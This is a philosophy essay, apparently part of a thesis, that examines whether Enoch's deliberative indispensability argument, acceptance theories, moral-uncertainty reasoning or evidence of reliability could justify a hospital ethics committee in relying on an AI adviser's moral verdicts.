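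Enoch thinks that explanation and deliberation differ from other activities because they are rationally non-optional. On his view, someone who resolved never again to ask what to do would be making a mistake. Lenman (2014), a severe critic, grants something close to this in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*. He observes that we could not give up deliberating the way we might give up golf or cigarettes, because we would have to give up living.

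The argument may be circular, because calling deliberation "rationally non-optional" looks like a normative claim, which someone who doubts that there are any normative truths won't grant. Faraci finds this striking because Enoch has made a similar complaint against constitutivists, who try to derive normative truths from what it takes to be an agent. Enoch asks them why anyone ought to be an agent. Swaine-Jameson (2022), in *Robust Metanormative Realism*, a thesis that defends Enoch, concedes that the argument begs the question as it stands. The thesis proposes treating rationality as a set of standards that a doubter can recognise without granting them any special authority, as one can recognise the rules of etiquette. The argument then has force against a doubter who wants to be rational, but less against one who asks why rationality matters.

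The step from needing something in deliberation to being justified in believing it requires the most defence. Enoch defends it with an account, developed with Joshua Schechter, of when we are justified in using our basic methods of forming beliefs. These methods include perception, memory, simple logical inference, and inference to the best explanation. They are basic in that we cannot support them without circular reasoning. Yet we seem justified in using them, while nobody seems justified in inferring the worst explanation. Enoch explains the difference by arguing that we are justified in using a basic method if, given how we are made, it is our only chance of succeeding in a project we cannot rationally abandon. The method need not guarantee success. Perception would fail us in a world where appearances had nothing to do with reality, but no other method would work in that world either.

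In *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder write that Enoch considers arguments from deliberation just as respectable as arguments from explanation. They remark that the world does not have to live up to our commitments, and many of Enoch's critics attack him on this point. His analogy with science does not depend on all of Quine's views. In *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, a reply to Alan Baker and Mary Leng, Enoch stresses that his argument can do without confirmational holism, and he does not claim that observations confirm the normative truths along with the rest of our theories.

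### Deliberating and picking

To argue that deliberation needs normative truths, Enoch first contrasts deliberating with picking. A shopper facing a shelf of identical packets of cereal just takes one. Someone deciding between a career in law and a career in philosophy, which is Enoch's own example, is trying to make the right choice. Enoch describes deliberation as "an attempt to eliminate arbitrariness by discovering (normative) reasons", and he thinks it makes sense only if there are reasons to discover.

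Cases in which the reasons favour no option over another support the contrast. Buridan's donkey stands between two identical bales of hay. A person in its position can decide which bale to take, but she cannot deliberate about it, because she believes that nothing favours one over the other. *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, which defends the claim that deliberation essentially involves normative concepts, takes this as evidence that deliberation draws on whatever the deliberator regards as reasons.

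The hospital committee could decide whether to tell the patient by tossing a coin, but the members would rightly feel that they had not done their job. When they argue, they act as if some answers were better than others, and as if this did not depend on their arguing. This seems true of most serious deliberation, whatever we conclude about its metaphysics.

Enoch rejects the suggestion that the members could avoid arbitrariness by consulting their desires. He grants that our desires may be enough to explain our actions to an observer, but replies that "when deliberating we know our desires are merely our desires". Suppose a doctor on the committee dreads the conversation with the patient and wants to keep quiet. She can ask whether that desire ought to count, and she can ask the same about a stronger opposing desire, such as the desire to be an honest doctor. A desire helps her deliberate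 only when she takes it to be a reason.

Natural facts raise a harder problem for Enoch. He argues that deliberation raises normative questions and that only normative truths can answer them. A survey might show that most dying patients want to know, but the committee could still wonder whether it ought to do what most of them want. However, a naturalist in metaethics can agree that the committee needs a normative truth and add that normative truths are complicated natural facts. Perhaps the truth of "he must be told" consists only in the fact that telling him would best serve the aims he would have if he understood his situation. The committee would then answer its normative question by discovering that natural fact.

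Enoch's case against naturalism relies mainly on the intuition that the normative and the natural are just too different for one to be a case of the other. Faraci complains that a naturalist could agree with almost everything in the first hundred pages of Enoch's book and then meet an intuition that she has heard from every opponent and does not share. Enoch acknowledges that he would have liked to say more against naturalism. It therefore helps to divide the case for robust realism, as Swaine-Jameson does, into an argument that there are normative facts and a separate argument that these facts are irreducible. The contrast between deliberating and picking gives some support to the first conclusion but very little to the second.

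### Two versions for the hospital committee

Enoch's argument was not about AI advisers, but it could be applied to them in a modest or an ambitious form. On the modest version, a committee that asks an adviser whether the patient must be told presupposes that there is a right answer and that the adviser could give it. On the ambitious version, deliberation cannot do without the adviser's own verdicts, so we are justified in believing them.

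The modest version captures a real difference between ways of using an adviser. If the committee were deadlocked and agreed to do whatever the machine printed, just to end the meeting, it would be using the machine as it might use a coin toss. If the committee had already decided and wanted a printout for the file, it would not be seriously consulting the adviser. In his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism*, Enoch makes the same qualification about deliberation in general, claiming that *sincere* deliberation requires belief in normative truths. A committee sincerely consults the adviser when it treats the answer as bearing on what it ought to do.

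*Practical Deliberation is Normative* gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. They cannot deliberate by considering what Napoleon would do in their place unless they think his choice has some bearing on which option is better. Similarly, the committee may ask what the adviser would recommend, but it can use the recommendation in its deliberation only if its members think the recommendation indicates something about what there is reason to do.

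The committee seems to need only the assumption that some answers are better than others. Saying that it presupposes one right answer may be too strong, because there could be two equally good ways to tell the man, or nothing that favours disclosure over silence. On the weaker assumption, an adviser would be useful if it kept the committee away from the bad answers.

Enoch's premises support only half of the modest version, the belief that there are better and worse answers. The committee needs that belief to deliberate, and deliberation is rationally non-optional. It needs the other belief, that the adviser could find the better answer, only to consult the adviser, which it can rationally give up. The members may be right that the adviser could succeed, but they need some other ground for thinking so.

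The ambitious version is harder to defend. By Enoch's test, the adviser's verdicts are instrumentally indispensable only if removing them would destroy or greatly reduce the committee's reason to deliberate. In this case they fail the test. If the hospital's contract with the supplier expired on the morning of the meeting, the committee would lose a source of help but would still have every reason to think carefully, since the patient's last months depend on what it decides. The existence of better and worse answers does pass the test, because if the members discovered that no answer was better than any other, they would have no reason to go on deliberating.

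The ambitious version is hard to defend through Enoch's account of basic methods. On this defence, the committee would treat "believe what the adviser says" as a method on a level with perception and memory, and claim to be justified in using it without further support. But Enoch's principle covers methods that we have to use because of how we are made, and it would be odd to count trust in a recently bought product among them. The principle also applies only to methods that do not rest on others, and trust in an adviser normally rests on several. The members must read its output, remember its past performance and know something of how the developers trained it, and any of these could give them grounds for trusting or doubting it.

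A better defence of the view appeals to our trust in what other people tell us. Some philosophers hold that this trust is a basic method of forming beliefs, because children could not learn anything unless they trusted speakers before they could check whether those speakers were reliable. Trust in AI advisers may be a new instance of this. But such trust holds by default only until we have reason for doubt, and it extends to the patient's sister and the hospital chaplain as much as to the machine. When they disagree with the adviser, this default gives the committee no way to decide whom to believe.

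Enoch's views on moral experts support reliance on advisers more than his indispensability argument does. In *shameless realism goes robust*, Marshall asked him why testimony should not work in morality if there are moral truths. Enoch answered that he saw no difference in principle between morality and subjects such as mathematics. He thought that moral expertise was possible and, with more confidence, that moral deference was often justified. He admitted that there was "something fishy" about both, and said that his challenge was to explain this fishiness in a way compatible with robust realism. He was talking about human experts, but if moral truths do not depend on us, there seems to be no reason in principle why only humans should be good at finding them.

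This does not justify returning to the ambitious version. We defer to experts because we think they are more likely to be right than we are, not because we need them.

Enoch also has to explain how anyone comes to be right about normative matters, since normative truths cause nothing, including our beliefs. He suggests that a third factor connects our beliefs to the truths. Evolution favoured creatures who believed that survival, and whatever promotes it, is good. Survival is in fact good, so our normative beliefs tend to be true. Lenman calls the story "starkly incredible", and objects that Enoch relies on a normative intuition to establish that survival is good when such intuitions are themselves in question.

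If we accept Enoch's account, an adviser that learned from human writing might indirectly acquire some of this agreement between belief and truth. But that would lend little support to its verdict on whether to tell a dying man his diagnosis. Telling him does little for anyone's survival, so evolution is unlikely to have prepared us to answer that question correctly. If anything connects the adviser's verdict with the truth, it has to be something more specific than this general agreement.

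### Judgements about evidence

Advisers also make epistemic judgements, which are normative but concern what we have reason to believe rather than morality. The hospital's adviser may say that the scan gives the doctors strong reason to believe that the cancer is incurable, or that nobody should infer from one survey what this patient wants.

Terence Cuneo, in *The Normative Web* (2007), uses such judgements to defend moral realism. His main argument is that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts. But there are epistemic facts, so there are moral facts too. The two are linked because epistemic facts share the features that make people suspicious of moral ones. They seem to bind us whatever we want. A man who would love to believe that he is well still ought not to believe it if his scan shows otherwise. It is also as hard to explain how the fact that he ought not to believe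 it could affect anything as to explain how wrongness could.

The premise that there are epistemic facts rests on a kind of indispensability. If a sceptic who denies these facts offers us reasons to agree with her, she assumes that there are reasons for belief, which is what she denies. If she offers none, she gives us no ground for changing our minds. Either way, she has no argument that we need to answer. Cuneo's sceptic is therefore worse off than a sceptic about morals, who can at least appeal to the evidence.

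The committee therefore cannot treat all normative talk as a matter of taste and still value the adviser's analysis. If one member says that the adviser's argument is better than the chaplain's, she is making an epistemic judgement of her own. Kelley develops a related thought from Enoch's side in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*. "Zetetic" means "concerned with inquiry", and Kelley argues that we are justified in believing in robust normative facts because creatures like us need that belief to inquire successfully. Kelley aims partly to avoid grounding justification in practical need as heavily as Enoch does.

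The parallel between epistemic and moral facts is open to doubt. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein, whom *Practical Deliberation is Normative* criticises, holds that reasoning about what to believe aims at truth, and that we can describe this aim without normative concepts. A doctor might then weigh how probable the scan makes each diagnosis without thinking about what she ought to believe. If "the evidence supports this" only reports a probability, we could accept such reports and still reject moral facts. Cuneo would have to reply that probabilities alone do not determine what we should believe. That seems right, because someone must still judge how high a probability is high enough.

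Cuneo's argument has the same limit as the modest version. It supports the belief that there are truths about what the evidence supports, but leaves open whether the adviser has found them. The committee does have more ways to check judgements about evidence. If the adviser says that scans of this kind indicate an incurable tumour nine times in ten, the hospital can follow a few hundred patients to test the claim, but it has no comparable way to test whether those patients ought to have known.

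### Lenman and the chicken sandwiches

Philosophers have generally thought Enoch's argument weak, although *In Defense of Deliberative Indispensability* (Lutz 2021) maintains that the existing criticisms miss its core. Lenman's criticism starts from a difficulty that Enoch himself saw. The more we build into the idea of deliberation, the more plausible it is that deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths, but the easier it becomes to do without deliberation of that kind. Enoch hoped to find a kind of deliberation that needs these truths and that we can't give up, but Lenman thinks there isn't one.

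Lenman deliberately uses everyday examples. In one, he is driving to Scotland on Christmas Day, when only petrol stations will be open and the food in them is bad. He likes chicken and has some in the fridge that will go off, so he should make chicken sandwiches. This reasoning can go well or badly, and someone who does it badly ends up eating a reheated pasty. Choosing a career is similar on a larger scale, since the choice can leave people happy and solvent, or bored or out of work.

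Enoch would say that all this is still arbitrary, because it depends on desires we happen to have. Lenman answers by comparing two people who turn on a radio. One, whom he borrows from the philosopher Warren Quinn, has a bare urge to turn on radios and no further aim. The other, Albert, wants to hear Bach's Mass in B Minor. He loves the piece, has an hour free, and values such music as part of the life he wants to lead. Albert can criticise any of his desires in the light of thousands of others. His choice isn't arbitrary in the way that the urge is, even if nothing outside human concerns supports his desires as a whole.

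Lenman calls it "schmeliberation" when we try to meet the standards set by our deepest concerns, without any interest in robust normative truths. Schmeliberation can succeed or fail, and it feels just like deliberation and nothing like picking a packet of cereal. So the experience of deliberating cannot show that we are doing anything more than schmeliberating. Lenman argues that if Enoch read his critics and lost his faith in robust realism, he would still care about his family, his book and justice, and would go on thinking about how to serve them. Similarly, the ethics committee would presumably still meet if all its members gave up robust realism.

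A defender of Enoch can say that the committee's conduct on Tuesday shows a commitment it disowned on Monday. *Practical Deliberation is Normative* offers the best grounds for this. We sometimes decide by asking what we want, and sometimes we set our wants aside. To explain the difference, it seems we must say that we take our desires to be relevant in some cases and not in others, which is a judgement about reasons. Albert himself steps back and asks which of his desires deserve consideration, rather than just following the strongest. On this account, schmeliberation already contains the normative thinking that Lenman wanted to leave out.

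This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we could deliberate without normative concepts, but Lenman doesn't think that. On his view, when Albert calls something a reason, he expresses desires that he identifies with on reflection, and he needs no independent realm of facts to support him. Björnsson and Francén Olinder add that this need not make deliberation self-absorbed. A person can deliberate under the rule "make people as happy as possible" without adding "as long as I care about their happiness". Her attitudes explain why she uses the rule, but they are not part of the rule.

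McPherson and Plunkett note that Enoch claims we need to believe in robust realism, not just in some normative truths, and that this is incompatible with reinterpretations on which talk of truth carries no metaphysical weight. Neither the feel of deliberation nor the need for normative concepts seems enough to support this stronger claim. Lenman's objection succeeds against it, and I think it would be decisive if Enoch could rely only on the experience of deliberation.

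The committee can keep a modest version of the argument on either view, since Lenman agrees that some answers are better than others. The views differ over what the adviser could teach the committee. On Enoch's view, a verdict could be true even if every member still recoiled from it after the fullest reflection. If Lenman is right, it is hard to see why the members should accept such a verdict. An adviser could still correct them on his view, but it would have to start from their concerns, for example by showing that silence conflicts with things they care about more deeply.

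### Clarke-Doane and the question that stays open

Clarke-Doane (2026) raises a different objection in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*. He grants that there are normative facts and that we know many of them, but argues that knowing them does not settle what to do. His immediate target is the philosopher Timothy Williamson, but he directs the argument at every view on which normative judgements state facts. He quotes Enoch's remark that normative facts are for "deliberating and deciding what to do".

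The argument uses a second property, what we "ought-twin" to do, which resembles what we ought to do but sometimes differs from it. The committee might have two advisers that never make mistakes. One reports what the committee ought to do, and its answer is "tell him". The other reports what the committee ought-twin to do, by a standard that gives families the last word, and its answer is "keep quiet". Both answers are true. The committee now knows all the relevant facts, but it can still wonder which adviser to follow. Learning that it ought to follow the first adviser doesn't help, because it also ought-twin to follow the second.

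Clarke-Doane considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to say that "ought" marks a deeper division in nature than "ought-twin" does. He answers with an example from Matti Eklund: if one community's word for "tasty" picked out a more fundamental chemical property than another's, we would not conclude that the first community had better taste in food. A second is to deny that there is a property of being what we ought-twin to do, but the committee could still ask whether to be guided by what it ought to do. A third appeals to rationality, which arguably requires us to intend what we believe we ought to do. Clarke-Doane replies that there will also be a twin of rationality, which requires us to intend what we believe we ought-twin to do.

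The most promising reply denies that the question stays open. *Practical Deliberation is Normative* suggests comparing a list of everything that bears on whether you ought to eat at a certain restaurant with a list of everything that bears on whether to eat there. The lists will be the same. If the committee is seriously wondering whether to follow the second adviser, it must be considering the reasons for and against doing so. It is then just asking what it ought to do, which it already knows. If there is no reason to follow the second adviser's standard, the standard is like a rule that we must touch our noses at every step. There are truths about what such a rule requires, but nobody needs to consider them when deciding what to do.

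Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma about what it means to "settle" a question. If settling is one more factual relation between knowledge and action, it too has a twin, and the committee can ask which relation to care about. If calling the question settled expresses a commitment to act, then the commitment ends the questioning, rather than a piece of knowledge. *Practical Deliberation is Normative* concedes part of this, accepting that there is a gap between the conclusion of deliberation and the decision, because people can judge that they ought to do something and fail to decide to do it.

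Enoch's premise is that normative truths are necessary for deliberation, not that they are sufficient to finish it, so the gap does not refute it. But Enoch wanted these truths because they would remove arbitrariness. If the choice between "ought" and "ought-twin" were arbitrary, the truths would only have moved the arbitrariness to that choice. He therefore needs to reply that deliberation is already about what we ought to do, and that someone deliberating cannot treat "ought-twin" as an equal rival.

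Clarke-Doane also doubts that normative knowledge is necessary. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child is in danger and that she can reach him. She doesn't also need to think that it would be good to help, and there would be something wrong with her if she stopped to check. A doctor on the committee might likewise think "he has affairs to settle" and go straight to "we'll tell him". People do think this way, but that doesn't show that the doctor's thinking is free of normative judgement. If she lets his unfinished affairs count in favour of telling him, she is already treating them as a reason, whether or not she puts it to herself in those words. Enoch and Lenman still disagree about whether, in doing so, she believes something that only a fact independent of all our attitudes could make true.

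## The view that reliance justifies acting on advice without believing it

Enoch and Lenman disagree about what could make "the patient must be told" true, but the chair of the hospital committee must plan the conversation whichever of them is right. She has to decide who will speak to the patient, whether his family should be in the room, and what to say if he asks how long he has. To make these decisions, she needs to use the verdict that he must be told as a premise. According to the acceptance view, that need can justify her in using the verdict, but it gives her no reason to believe it.

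The best argument for this view is that if the committee cannot do its work without a verdict, that need gives it a practical reason to use one but no evidence that the verdict is true. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes the standard picture of belief, on which beliefs form more or less automatically in response to evidence and nobody can choose to believe something because it would be useful or kind. People can, however, accept things for such reasons. A practical need can therefore justify acceptance, whereas Enoch has to explain how it could support a belief.

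### Belief and acceptance

L. Jonathan Cohen developed the distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, someone who believes a claim tends to feel that it is true when she considers it, and she cannot produce this feeling at will. Someone who accepts a claim adopts a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" it, which means including it among her premises whether or not she feels that it is true. Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. The same question applies to the committee's minutes. If they record that the patient must be told, they may report a policy that all five members have adopted, although two of them feel no conviction.

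Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, emphasised that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. He distinguished acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence. In Soter's version of the barrister example, the lawyer accepts her client's innocence in the courtroom but not at brunch with her friends. The chair might likewise accept the verdict when she plans the conversation, but not when she reviews the adviser's contract, since she would learn nothing about the adviser's quality by assuming that its verdicts are correct.

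Acceptance has limits. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, imagines the captain of an American football defence who thinks the most likely next play is a plunge up the middle. The captain isn't sure, but he accepts that this will be the play and lines up his players accordingly. Alston adds that the captain could not have accepted that the quarterback would run the wrong way. Similarly, the committee probably could not accept the adviser's verdict if it found that verdict absurd.

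### Using a theory without believing all of it

The most developed account of acceptance comes from the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* sets out Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they say about observable things and events is true. To accept a theory, a scientist need only believe that it is empirically adequate and commit herself to working within it. She can use a theory of electrons to design instruments, explain results and answer students' questions as an authority, while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist.

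Even this modest belief goes beyond the evidence, because nobody will ever make all the possible measurements. A realist may therefore say that she might as well believe the whole theory. Van Fraassen replied that "might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb" is not a principle of epistemology. Believing the rest of the theory adds to the risk of being wrong, and she can do her work without that belief.

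The chair could treat the adviser the same way, reasoning from its verdicts and explaining them to junior doctors without believing them. But van Fraassen described the aim of science and did not forbid belief in electrons. Applied to advice, his account would show that the chair can use the verdict without believing it, but not that believing it is a mistake.

The analogy is weakest on what the chair should believe instead of the advice. She can check some of what the adviser tells her, such as what most patients want or whether this man is likely to guess, but the word "must" adds nothing she can observe. Suppose two advisers agree about every observable matter and disagree about whether to tell him. By van Fraassen's standard they are equally good. But the committee may wrong a dying man if it picks the wrong adviser, whereas a physicist who picks the false one of two empirically adequate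 theories will never see it make a wrong prediction. Accepting advice must therefore depend on something besides its fit with observation, most naturally how likely the verdict is to be right and how much would be lost if it were ignored.

### Acting on a verdict that is probably false

Suppose the committee's credence, or degree of confidence, that the patient must be told is 0.4. It gives the remaining 0.6 to the view that it should respect the family's wishes. If it tells him wrongly, it spoils part of the time he has left, at a cost of 2. If it withholds the diagnosis wrongly, it takes away his last chance to settle his affairs and say what he wants to say, at a cost of 10. The right choice costs nothing on either view. Then:

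Expected cost of telling = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

Expected cost of withholding = 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the committee should tell him, even though it thinks the verdict is probably false. Given these stakes, it should tell him whenever its credence in the verdict is above one in six.

The advice can change what the members should do. If their credence was 0.1 before they consulted the adviser, telling had an expected loss of 1.8 and withholding had an expected loss of 1, so they should have kept quiet. If the advice gives them good reason to raise their credence to 0.4, they should now speak, even though they still have no reason to believe what the adviser told them.

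Doctors reason in this way about facts when they treat a suspected infection before the test results arrive. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that we should reason the same way about moral claims. In one of their cases, Susan, a doctor, has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would raise the woman's welfare to 50 or the chimpanzee's to 100, and half each would raise both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a person's. Treating either patient alone has an expected value of 50, while splitting the vial has an expected value of 73.5. Susan therefore ought to split the vial, even though she is certain that this is not the best act, because it is slightly wrong on both views.

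MacAskill and colleagues conclude that "ought" has two senses here, and they use "appropriate" for what someone should do given her moral uncertainty. Telling the patient can be appropriate even if the committee ought, in the ordinary sense, to keep quiet. The adviser's output may be ambiguous in the same way. If the system has already taken the stakes into account, "tell him" may mean only that telling him is the safer option, and the committee would be wrong to read it as a finding about the patient's rights.

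Susan's case also shows that someone can act without belief and without accepting anyone's verdict. The committee could ask the man how much he wants to know. Supporters of disclosure may think this too timid, and the family may think it gives the secret away. If asking him carries a loss of 1 on either view, its expected loss is 1, which is lower than the expected loss from telling him outright.

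Acting on a verdict can be a good bet in one decision without making the verdict a good premise in the next. If the patient had to be told, then perhaps the doctor who kept quiet last week deserves a reprimand, but a reprimand would be hard to defend on a credence of 0.4. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, proposed that we decide whether to accept an ethical theory as a basis for action by considering both its probability and how much is at stake according to it. Since the stakes change from one decision to another, this supports Bratman's claim that acceptance depends on context.

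### Comparing moral costs

The calculation assumes that the committee has definite credences and clear options, and that it should minimise expected cost. Above all, it assumes that a cost of 2 on the family's view and a cost of 10 on the other view are measured on the same scale. If wrongly telling him had a cost of 20 instead of 2, the expected cost of telling would be 12 and the committee should keep quiet. The answer changes once the cost of wrongly telling him passes about 6.7, so it depends heavily on how costs on the two views are compared.

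Such a rate may not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that many moral theories do not measure wrongs on a single scale. A Kantian who thinks concealment violates the patient's dignity doesn't usually claim it is five times as bad as upsetting him.

One way to find a rate is to look for principles the theories share. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, limits such comparisons to classes of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support them. The committee may be able to make one here, because both sides care how the man spends his last months, and they could measure the value of his control over his own life against that. Ted Lockhart proposed another way, which treats the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size on every theory. In a choice between telling and withholding,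 the two possible mistakes are then equally serious, so the committee should follow the more likely view and keep quiet, which reverses the verdict. A general problem with this method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that judging each choice separately can lead to a series of choices that is worse than some alternative on every theory being considered.

The committee could avoid all comparisons by acting on the view it finds most probable, which again means silence. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, criticises a similar habit in the design of automated decision-makers, where people who are unsure what a machine should aim at "just pick" an objective. Cox argues that this ignores the stakes. More radically, Brian Weatherson denies that moral uncertainty bears on what we should do at all. If he is right and the family's view is true, then telling the man is wrong, and its low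 expected badness is no defence. But this does not help the committee decide, since it does not know which view is true.

Taking stakes into account is also risky, because an adviser can exaggerate them. If the harm of wrongly withholding the diagnosis were 1,000, a credence of just over 0.002 would be enough to require disclosure. An adviser that described every mistake as a catastrophe could therefore direct the committee's conduct even if its members believed almost nothing it told them. The committee should be at least as careful about the source of its harm estimates as it is about the source of its verdicts.

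### Does deliberation need belief after all?

Enoch describes deliberation as an attempt to discover reasons, so he might object that a committee that acts on a verdict it thinks false is gambling rather than deliberating. But people can try to find the right answer without believing that they have found it. The members may believe that some answers are better than others, argue for as long as they can, and still be only 0.4 confident in the verdict when they have to decide.

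The committee does end with a belief that telling him is appropriate. Whether it needs that belief depends on what the conclusion of practical reasoning is. Brunero's *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* discusses three proposals, that it is an action, an intention, or a belief about what one has reason to do. If it is an action or an intention, the committee can finish deliberating without any such belief. If it is a belief, the committee's belief about what is appropriate seems to be enough.

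Sincerity is a bigger problem when the committee explains its decision to the family. Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to uncertainty about what they ought to do will not generally explain their decisions in a way that matches how they reached them. If the committee wrote that the patient must be told, it would likewise suggest a conviction that its members lack. They could instead write that they were unsure and thought silence was the worse risk. That would be honest, but it might not comfort the family.

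Another objection is that the calculation rests on normative beliefs. The committee has to judge that one mistake is five times as bad as the other, and that minimising expected cost is the right response to doubt. If it accepts these judgements without believing them, it needs a further calculation to justify accepting them, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues reply that human beings cannot be uncertain at infinitely many levels, and that at some level a person will have no doubts about how to proceed. This explains why the committee will eventually stop. However, they allow that someone may have no doubts only because she has not considered the question, in which case her lack of doubt does not justify how she proceeds.

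A defender of acceptance should therefore concede that people who act on advice they do not believe still need some normative beliefs of their own. The view can survive this concession, since it concerned only the adviser's verdicts and not every normative judgement. But the committee can't avoid needing such beliefs by also asking the adviser how bad each kind of error would be, because it would then need some reason to trust the adviser's claim that wrongful silence is five times as bad as wrongful disclosure.

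### When acceptance becomes a habit

Suppose the hospital has followed its adviser for ten years. If someone asks the chair whether patients like this one must be told, she answers yes. She draws conclusions from the claim, bases plans on it, and would be surprised to learn it was false. Alston lists six tendencies that come with believing something, and on his account acceptance brings all of them except the tendency to feel that the claim is true. The others may be weaker in someone who merely accepts it. A philosopher who identifies beliefs with dispositions to reason and act might say that the chair now believes the claim, whatever she calls her attitude.

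Changing the stakes may still help show whether the chair believes the verdict or only accepts it. If she only accepts it, she should reconsider when she meets a patient whom the news would harm much more. If she regards the matter as settled, she may look only for a gentler way to tell him. The test is imperfect because a believer who is less than certain should also consider the stakes.

Soter offers a psychological account of the difference. On this account, someone who accepts a claim against her own opinion suppresses that opinion's usual effects on her reasoning and conduct, using the same mechanisms people use to regulate their emotional responses. If this is right, the chair has to keep suppressing her own opinion, and after ten years she may have stopped. The experiments in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people's moral judgements also suggest that users will not reliably keep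 what they act on separate from what they think. But if the chair has come to believe the verdict through habit, the habit has given her no evidence for it.

### The indispensability argument without belief

The acceptance view leaves the first two premises of the argument about AI advisers as they were and changes the rest:

- If relying on something is indispensable to a rationally non-optional project, we are practically justified in accepting it for that project.
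- So we are practically justified in accepting the normative judgements of AI advisers.

This version doesn't have to show that relying on a judgement justifies believing it. Its defenders must still find a project that no one can rationally give up and that no one can carry out without AI advisers. They also can't treat all normative claims this way, because someone who accepted that there are normative truths but gave no credence to any particular one would have zeros in place of 0.4 and 0.6, and so no expected losses to compare.

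Even in the revised argument, the committee's need for advice provides less support than it seems to. The calculation favoured telling the man whether or not the committee could have managed without its adviser. Given the stakes described, the advice supports telling him only if it justifies a credence above one in six. The members' need for advice cannot show that it does, because they would need advice just as much if their adviser were bad.

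## The view that only evidence of reliability justifies belief

The chair may act on "tell him" without believing it, but only if the verdict is probable enough given the stakes. The acceptance view leaves open where that probability comes from. According to the reliability view, it must come from evidence about the adviser. Like a colleague's word, a verdict supports belief because there is reason to think its source tends to be right on such questions. The committee's need for an answer does not strengthen that reason.

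This view about AI advisers is a version of what Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, calls reductionism about testimony. Non-reductionists think a speaker's word also provides some justification of its own, but they could accept the view for AI advisers too, since the default trust we give human speakers need not extend to a new product.

### What a verdict is worth

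Suppose the committee thinks it as likely as not that the patient must be told. Its adviser says "tell him" with probability 0.8 if that is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the committee's new credence:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the adviser says "tell him" with probability 0.5 whether or not telling him is right, the same calculation gives 0.5, and the committee has learned nothing. How badly the members need help does not affect the result, even if they are deadlocked and the family is waiting, because no term in the calculation represents it.

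The committee's odds start at 1 to 1, and the good adviser's verdict multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. This ratio is different from the adviser's accuracy. If nine patients in ten ought to be told, an adviser that recommends disclosure every time is right in 90% of cases. But it would give the same verdict whether or not this patient ought to be told, so its ratio is 1 and its verdict leaves the odds unchanged.

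The acceptance view also requires such a ratio. In the earlier example, the advice raised the committee's credence from 0.1 to 0.4, which takes a ratio of 6. An adviser with a ratio of 4 would raise it only to about 0.31, but that would still justify telling him, because any ratio above 1.8 would be enough given the stakes in that example. So acting on advice requires some evidence of reliability, though it may require much less than believing the advice does.

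Suppose the committee starts again from 0.5 and consults both the first adviser and a second of the same quality that makes its errors independently. If the second adviser's verdict is also "tell him", the odds go from 4 to 16, and the credence rises to about 0.94. If the second adviser simply repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 0.8. Advisers trained on similar texts probably fall somewhere in between. For instance, if the second adviser copies the first half the time and judges independently the rest of the time, its agreement has a probability of 0.9 if the verdict is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, so the credence rises only to about 0.86.

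### Should the committee keep its own reasons?

If the committee has good evidence that its adviser does better than its members, it is not obvious why they should keep weighing the case themselves. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) discusses this question for medicine and finance but not for moral advice, so applying it to the committee extends Lange's view.

Lange starts from Christoph Jäger's account of epistemic authority. Roughly, an authority for someone on a subject is much better placed than she is to reach the truth about it and is able and willing to help her do so, and she correctly recognises this. Some philosophers add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange rejects this requirement because some AI systems already seem to play the role of authorities without meeting it. He calls such systems artificial epistemic authorities.

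According to what he calls AI Preemptionism, the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed the argument for this view for human authorities, and it is based on track records. If the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement risks making you less accurate.

This argument does not show that the committee should discard its own reasons. Suppose the committee's unaided judgement has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, against the adviser's 0.8/0.2, and their errors are independent. If both favour telling him, the committee's credence in that answer should be about 0.90. If the adviser favours telling him and the committee's own judgement does not, its credence in the adviser's answer should be about 0.63. The track-record argument is right that someone who had to back one answer should back the adviser's in both cases.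 But a committee that discarded its own reasons would have a credence of 0.8 in both, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. This error matters because the committee's decision depends on weighing its confidence against the stakes.

Lange's own objections are that familiar problems with deferring to human authorities get worse with machines. An authority may not know something that the layperson knows, and a system's impressive record encourages users to assume it has taken everything into account. People can also get stuck in communities that have taught them to trust the wrong authorities, and AI systems can shape what their users see while showing few signs of failure, such as hesitation. Finally, a user who gives up her own reasons may get none in return, because many systems give only an output. The objections about hesitation and reasons apply better to a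 program that classifies X-rays than to a current language model, which will hedge and argue at length if asked. But the arguments it writes may not be what produced its verdict, so they could also make a failure harder to spot.

Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the output is one reason among the user's others. In practice, he would have the user defer to the system unless:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
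- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

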